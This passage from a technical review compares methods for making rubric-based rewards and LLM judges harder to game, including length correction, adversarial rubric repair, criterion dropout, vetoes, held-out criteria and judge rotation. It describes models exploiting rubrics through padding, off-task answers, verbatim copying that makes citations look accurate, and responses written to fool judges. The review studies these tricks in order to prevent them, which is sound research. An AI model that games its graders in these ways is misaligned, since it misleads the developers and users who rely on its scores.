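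| Model | Average length | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

The correction for length moved GPT-5.1 from first place to last. Its extra 1,300 characters more than explain its lead over GPT-5 in the raw scores. This doesn't show that OpenAI made GPT-5.1 wordy to win points on HealthBench, since chat models become longer-winded for many reasons and OpenAI published the correction itself. The correction also helped the newest model, GPT-5.5, which moved from fourth place to third and from 5.8 points behind the leader to 1.2.

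The score changes gradually around 2,000 characters, so developers have no threshold there to aim for. A response of 2,010 characters loses only 0.06 points. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate, so an answer of 1,000 characters gains 6. Whether that is fair depends on what the shorter answer leaves out. The formula deducts as much from a long answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction as from an equally long one that repeats itself.

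The penalty also does little to discourage short additions. An extra checklist item of 50 characters lowers a HealthBench score by 0.3 points, but it can raise the score by several times as much if the judge accepts it. Shorter answers aren't necessarily better either, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found when it halved the response limit. A length penalty reduces the gain from padding, but it doesn't measure whether the answer includes the important advice.

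## Rubric designs that resist gaming

HealthBench's length penalty corrects the score after grading, without changing the rubric. Other remedies change the rubric or how a judge applies it, at different times. Before training, ProRubric groups its criteria and *Chasing the Tail* refines its rubric, but neither tests its rubric against answers written to exploit it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

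Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, add that test. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt, then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. The judge scores this answer. If it gets full marks, a separate call to the model, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
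3. If so, the model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing call finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In the trial example, a summary written to game the rubric might give both bleeding rates correctly and add that the drug reduced deaths. The repaired rubric would then include a criterion that penalizes that claim.

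Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote, attacked and repaired the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. On the nine sets of answer pairs, the judge picked the better answer 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, 70.1% with the first rubrics and 74.0% with the *Chasing the Tail* method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without planting a fault. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the first ones, and were also more accurate with five other judges, three of them from outside OpenAI. The gain was smaller when a better model wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, the method raised accuracy by 11.5 points with Gemini but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose first rubrics already scored 85.4%.

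The repaired rubrics also worked better in training. On HealthBench Hard, whose criteria the training never used, Qwen2.5-7B's score for communication rose from 52.7 to 56.3 with the repaired rubrics and fell to 51.2 with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics. But the search can find only faults that Gemini can propose and recognise, and a model in training may find others. The paper calls its evidence about reward hacking indirect, because it compares finished models rather than tracking quality during training.

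### Scoring a random part of the rubric

With a fixed rubric, the same trick earns reward at every training step. Yang and colleagues at Scale AI propose Rubric Dropout, which makes a trick earn reward only some of the time. At each step, the method randomly drops some of the prompt's criteria from the reward, usually 30% or 50% of them, but always keeps at least three. It uses the same criteria for all 16 answers in the group, since GRPO would otherwise compare answers scored on different criteria. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

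Suppose two summaries each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If the software omits each criterion with probability f = 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but they vary by different amounts:

standard deviation of the lead = √(f(1 − f) Σ dₖ²)

Here dₖ is the lead on criterion k. The standard deviation is 2 for the first summary and 1 for the second. A noisier signal should make a model slower to learn tricks that depend on one criterion, although Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

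The table gives average scores from the study's reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Model and test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HealthBench Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
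| Qwen3-4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-8B fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. In medicine, omitting 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than omitting none.

The medical gains are also too small to rely on. A repeat of the 50% run with Qwen3-4B scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which erases the gain. The science gains are larger and appear at every model size.

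Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria measure the same thing, 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time, so at least one usually remains and still rewards the trick. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, but the 2.8-point lead comes from a repeat run that scored low. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

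Neither version can supply a missing criterion, so if the full rubric has no rule against inventing a fall in deaths, no subset of it will. A hospital would probably also want to exempt its vetoes from dropout, which the paper mentions but doesn't test.

### Closing loopholes with a reference answer

*CARE* changes the rubric as the model learns. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the method keeps only prompts for which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 both accept the answer. Each training step then has four parts:

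1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scores the group's answers.
2. The judge compares the top-scoring answer with the reference answer, checking each criterion that the top answer met.
3. If the answer met a criterion through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto against the trick.
4. If it finds no trick, the judge looks for the most important difference between the two answers and uses it to sharpen a criterion or add one.

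The new rubric takes effect when the prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the model wrote Python code. *CARE* added a veto on anything that wasn't a broadcast script.

The reward is

reward = (criteria met / all criteria) × v₁ × v₂ × …

where each v is 1 if the answer respects that veto and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9, or zero if the one it fails is a veto.

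The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on InfoBench, which tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard 2.0, a newer version of the chat benchmark. The researchers removed the veto and the reference answer only from the version that closes loopholes, not from the full method.

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Closing loopholes only | 5.3 | 82.9 |
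| The same, without the veto | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| The same, without the reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Sharpening criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| Full *CARE* | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Without the veto, an answer could make up for a trick by meeting other criteria. The gain shrank by more than half on Arena-Hard and disappeared on InfoBench.

Removing the reference answer lowered the score more on InfoBench, where it fell below that of the fixed rubric. False alarms are a likely cause. With a reference answer, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 both agreed that the judge had found a real trick in 95.2% of cases; without one, they both agreed in 65.3%. Human annotators, who checked 200 cases, agreed 99.1% and 67.1% of the time, respectively.

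Both halves of the method seem necessary for long training. Gemini 3 Pro compared the model's answers with GPT-4.1's reference answers throughout. The win rate peaked near step 100 with the fixed rubric and near step 200 with sharpening alone. With full *CARE* it was still rising at step 300, and in three repeat runs it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers reached only 1.3 on Arena-Hard, so the model didn't gain simply by copying GPT-4.1.

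*CARE* makes each training step 41% slower and needs a task with at least one valid reference answer. GPT-4.1 writes that answer from the rubric, so the answer may share the rubric's gaps. If neither the reference summary nor the top-scoring one mentions patients over 75, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### Drawing criteria from current answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria to the rubric at each step, without using a reference answer. It forms eight pairs of answers to a prompt, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences between the answers that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the original ones, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers on all of them.

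With Qwen2.5-7B, the new criteria raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. On the study's own general prompts, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 68.2%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Criteria drawn from single answers instead of pairs reached only 48.1% on AlpacaEval.

The paper proves that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria that the rubric omits. Adding omitted criteria therefore helps, but the ones o3-mini proposes are guesses at what is missing. When *CARE* tested the method on the same model, the method did better than a fixed rubric on Arena-Hard 2.0 (6.8 against 5.3) but worse on InfoBench (80.4 against 83.3). *CARE* proposes a competing method, but the mixed result is consistent with the concern that some differences between answers are incidental.

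*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. GPT-4.1 writes the starting criteria from search results. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the answers in a group, along with what their searches found, and adds criteria for new strengths and penalties for new tricks, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers. The software then deletes added criteria on which all the answers tie and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

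Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The evolving criteria contributed little of this, since training with the starting criteria alone lowered scores by at most about 2 points in a separate comparison. The method doesn't depend on a stronger judge. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 with the GPT models and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model that training started from, wrote the criteria and did the judging.

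Keeping the criteria with the widest spread can remove penalties that are still useful. Once no answers copy, the penalty for copying has no spread, so the software deletes it. Nothing then discourages copying until it returns and GPT-4.1 detects it again. In the dropout study, a method that gave extra weight to criteria with varied verdicts scored 27.0 on HealthBench Hard, below the 28.2 scored with no remedy. The researchers suspect that this weighting puts the most pressure on criteria the model is learning to game. But this was a single run with a fixed list of criteria, so it isn't conclusive for *DR Tulu*.

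### Giving the judge less to get wrong

Yu and colleagues' method, RLR³, protects the verdicts rather than the rubric. A language model copies a value out of the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value, which the model never sees. For the bleeding criterion, the model would copy the rates from the summary, and the program would check them against 3% and 1%. If the model saw those two figures, it might report both even when the summary gave only one.

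A judge grades the criteria that a program can't check. It gets a written reference but not the image the question is about, because with the image it might work out the answer itself and give the response credit for it.

Yu and colleagues tested these safeguards by having the system grade 1,000 deliberately bad responses of four types. The table shows how often the system gave undeserved credit on three of those types.

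| Version | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Language model sees the correct values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were correct on about 95% of ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would have missed these differences. The safeguards help only modestly, and the program needs a known value to check. It could confirm that a summary includes both bleeding rates even when they are buried in the last line.

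*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud et al., 2026) removes the judge from training. The model writes an answer from the prompt alone, while a frozen copy of the original model is also given the rubric. Training then moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the frozen copy's. Across four Qwen models, rubric scores rose by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Without a judge in training, the model can't learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, but it still learns from a rubric that may have gaps.

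### Testing a finished model

A hospital that buys a model can make its own test harder to game, even though it has no control over the model's training. It usually can't use the detection signals described earlier, because they require training logs or the model's probabilities.

The hospital can make its rubric harder to game by holding some criteria back from vendors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used this method to expose the damage from training, with physicians' criteria that the reward had never included. The held-out criteria must measure something new, since scores on a near-copy of a published criterion will rise along with scores on the original. The hospital could group criteria by wording, as Block Dropout does, and hold back whole groups. A low held-out score may only mean that those criteria are harder. A stronger sign of gaming is that a vendor's new version improves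 on the published criteria but not on the held-out ones.

The hospital can also rotate judges, but one judge has to score all the models in a round, because some judges mark more harshly than others. If the hospital picks one of three judges at random after the vendors have submitted their models, a trick that fools only one judge has a one-in-three chance of working. But a trick that fools all three always works, and judges from different companies share preferences. Rotation therefore protects better against one judge's quirks than against padding, which raises scores from many judges.

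Comparing answers without a rubric can reveal faults that no criterion mentions, as it did in Scale AI's medical runs. But judges without a rubric often overlook omissions, and they can disagree completely about which model is better. When rubric scores and comparisons without a rubric favour different models, someone at the hospital should read the answers.

### Keeping the rubric private

Rezaei and colleagues also found that showing a model the rubric raised its rubric scores by 31 to 46 points. Qwen2.5-7B went from 33 to 78 on medical prompts. Many of those answers may have been better, since a rubric tells the model what to include. But the hospital wants a model that gives a board the bleeding rates it needs without being told to, and a test with a public rubric can't measure that.

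Keeping a rubric secret gives limited protection, because a model in training can learn to exploit it from the scores alone. A vendor can do something similar by submitting a summary, then resubmitting it with one added sentence to see whether the score changes. The hospital would need to limit the number of submissions or report only rounded scores.

Secrecy harms vendors the most. A vendor that gets a score of 0.65 without an explanation doesn't know that the bleeding rate was missing, and it can't challenge a wrong verdict. It may also lose marks for something it couldn't have known, such as the age of the hospital's patients. Secrecy also protects bad rubrics from criticism. Outside researchers could check HealthBench's judge against physicians because OpenAI had published the criteria and the physicians' verdicts.

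A reasonable compromise is to publish the general requirements and the anchors, with worked examples, and keep the test prompts and their specific criteria private until the round is over. The hospital can then release everything, including the verdicts, and hear appeals. It will need new prompts and criteria for the next round, which is expensive.

### Who judged the remedies?

Language models also judged the remedies, so a remedy might only have taught a model to score well with two judges instead of one. The studies differ in how well they can rule this out.

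| Remedy | Training judge | Who or what scored the trained models | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Answer pairs with a known better answer |
| Rubric Dropout | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None by people |
| *CARE* | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 3 Pro, for win rates | People checked 200 reference answers and 200 decisions about tricks |
| Online Rubrics | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the study's own prompts | Answer keys on two tests; human grades helped choose the training judge |
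| *DR Tulu* | GPT-4.1-mini | Each benchmark's standard judge | People wrote or verified the benchmarks' rubrics |
| RLR³ | A judge trained on other models' verdicts | Mostly answer keys, with GPT-4o-mini for open-ended answers | None by people |
| Self-distillation | None | GPT-5.4 | None by people |

The objection is strongest against RubricArmor's training results, because both judges belong to the same family. It also applies to *DR Tulu* on HealthBench, where the standard judge is GPT-4.1, although the run with Qwen3-8B as the training judge improved there too. Rubric Dropout, *CARE* and Online Rubrics all have results from a judge in another family. Those results make it less likely that the gains reflect one family's preferences, but they don't rule out preferences that all the judges share.

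Results that need no judge are therefore especially useful. RLR³ has the most, since its benchmarks mainly compare answers with a key. Online Rubrics raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 36.2% to 38.1%, a gain of only about four questions out of 198. In the dropout study's science runs, the 8B model trained without dropout hit the length limit on every answer late in training, which can be checked without a judge.

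None of the gains reported here was measured by having people compare the finished models' answers. Such a test need not be large. If experts prefer one model's answers 60% of the time, about 200 blind comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.
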